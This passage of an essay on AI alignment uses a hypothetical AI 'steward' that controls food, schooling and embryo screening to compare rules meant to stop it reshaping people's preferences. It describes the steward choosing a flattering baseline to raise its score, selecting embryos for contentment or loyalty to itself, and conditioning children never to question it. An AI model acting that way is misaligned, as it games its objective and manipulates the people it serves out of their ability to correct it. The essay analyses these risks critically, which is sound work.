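| The steward's school carries on as usual | 15 | None | 67% |

A steward that can choose its own baseline will choose the frugal village, because that gives it a score 33 points higher than the advertising baseline would, without any change in how it feeds or teaches people. The designers therefore have to choose the baseline themselves. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right reference depends on the setting, and for education it might be a human tutor. A tutor is a sensible reference for a maths lesson, but a much vaguer one for a whole childhood, and vaguer still after three generations, when nobody can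 remember a settlement without the steward.

### Acting only where every preference approves

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal does without a single correct set of preferences. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

*EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(policy) ≥ *EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(inaction) for every reachable *θ*

*EU*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the expected total score by reward function *θ*, and a state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. The rule, called ParetoUD, picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is better by at least one reward function and at least as good by all the others.

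Take the two generations again, and suppose people can have either ordinary preferences or cheap ones. Each column judges both generations' rations by one fixed set of preferences:

| Plan | By ordinary preferences | By cheap preferences | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Yes |
| Select, at a cost of 2 units a head | 40 + 50 = 90 | 80 + 100 = 180 | No |
| Select, at no cost | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Yes, on a tie |
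| Double the second generation's supply | 50 + 100 = 150 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Yes |

The rule correctly rejects selection that uses up rations and prefers doubling the supply to selection that uses none. If the steward can't double the supply, the rule still permits selection that uses no rations, but only because these scores measure nothing except rations. A resident who objects to the selection itself would rate it below inaction and so block it.

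People can also object to good plans. Bob has only two reachable states of mind, and inaction is already the only policy he would approve in both. The steward can select embryos and run schools, so the preferences it can reach include those of everyone it could create or raise. It could raise an ascetic who believes that comfort corrupts, and she would vote against doubling the supply. As the steward becomes more powerful, it faces more vetoes because it could create more people.

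The designers could restrict the vetoes to people who would exist without the steward, but that again requires a baseline. If they give vetoes only to the people the steward creates, the steward chooses who holds the vetoes.

The test uses inaction as its baseline, so inaction always passes. *Constructive Alignment* therefore argues that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that robustness to every preference isn't enough without some view about which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is very conservative, but add that if none of a system's possible actions is unambiguously good, its designers might ask whether to build it at all. That question is reasonable for a machine that would control the clinic, the school and the food supply.

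### Leaving the decisions to many people

The designers could also take these decisions away from the steward. It would still manage food, energy and housing, but people would choose their own partners and embryos, and many separate parents and teachers would decide how to bring up children. Applying this rule doesn't require predicting what people would otherwise have wanted.

Its main advantage is that separate people have different aims. Using a fairly good genetic score to choose the most agreeable of ten embryos would make a child about 0.34 standard deviations more agreeable. If the steward chose this way for every couple, the whole generation would shift by that much. If 60% of couples chose the most agreeable embryo and 40% the least, the generation would shift by only 0.34 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.07. But if the split were 90% to 10%, it would shift by 0.27 without anyone having planned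 it.

One might object that parents and teachers have no special right to shape the future either, and Carlsmith makes a version of this point. If nobody deliberately influences future people's values, those values will come from chance, natural selection and the side effects of other decisions. If only you hold back, they will also come from whoever is still trying to influence them. Carlsmith thinks that holding back is often wise, and a good way to avoid becoming a tyrant, but he doubts that it is always better. Other people are agents like you, so it is unclear why their influence should be more legitimate than yours. Natural processes produced smallpox and dementia, and they aren't guided by concern for how anyone's life goes. He also argues that humans are part of nature, so our choices are among the ways nature shapes the future.

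This is a good argument against the claim that chance or other people are always better sources of values, but the institutional rule doesn't depend on that claim. Many separate people can be safer than the steward even if their values are worse on average, because no one of them can shape everybody, and people who disagree survive to correct the mistakes. Carlsmith himself wants a fair, inclusive and politically legitimate process, and wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes irrevocable choices. He also notes that people have established ethical practices for raising children but not for creating AI systems.

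If the steward writes the embryo reports, ranks the dating profiles and supplies the textbooks, a thousand people may choose freely among options it arranged, but their decisions will not be fully independent. The model in *Constructive Alignment* separates the actions an AI chooses from the way it presents options to people, which designers and institutions can control. The steward's designers could also put independent human organizations in charge of the reports, profiles and textbooks. The steward would still have some influence as long as it decides what to build, because children will get used to whatever it builds.

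### Six acts

The table applies these rules, and those from earlier sections, to six things the steward might do. It assumes that:

- the baseline is a human-run settlement that teaches children to read but doesn't screen embryos;
- the steward is open about what it does, and people who come to want more have real alternatives;
- selecting for contentment means choosing embryos likely to want less, and selecting for loyalty means choosing those likely to have mild trust in the steward;
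- the last act is conditioning children so that they can never question that trust.

"No motive" means that the act no longer raises the steward's score, not that the rule forbids it.

| Rule | Teach reading | Screen for a fatal disease | Teach frugality | Select for contentment | Select for loyalty | Remove the capacity to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow harm prohibition | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on how the children fare |
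| No manipulation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Autonomy as an end state | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No using people merely as a means | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive |
| No credit for changing preferences or trust | Motive remains | Motive remains | No motive | No motive | No motive | No motive |
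| Unsteerable goal, or natural-shifts reward | Motive remains | Motive remains | No motive | No motive | Motive remains | Motive remains |
| No influence on preferences | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Every reachable preference approves | One objector blocks it | One objector blocks it | One objector blocks it | One objector blocks it | One objector blocks it | One objector blocks it |
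| Many separate humans decide | Humans decide | Humans decide | Humans decide | Humans decide | Humans decide | Humans decide |

Under the no-credit rule, the steward still has a reason to teach reading, because people who can read a medicine label stay healthier whatever they want from life. It also has a reason to screen for a fatal disease, because the children live longer. Neither benefit depends on changing anyone's preferences, so this rule separates the first two acts from the other four better than any other rule in the table.

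The ban on influence applies equally to screening and to selecting for loyalty, because screening also affects what people want, since families who lose a child come to want different things from families who don't. The approval rule doesn't distinguish teaching children to read from making them unable to reconsider their views, because each would draw an objection from someone the steward could have raised.

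The no-credit rule also has a gap. If a couple asks the clinic for the embryo most likely to trust authority, the steward gains nothing by agreeing but has no reason to refuse. Leaving the decision to humans doesn't help, because the couple are the humans who decide. They could also raise their child never to question what they teach, unless parents share the steward's duty to leave people able to reconsider.
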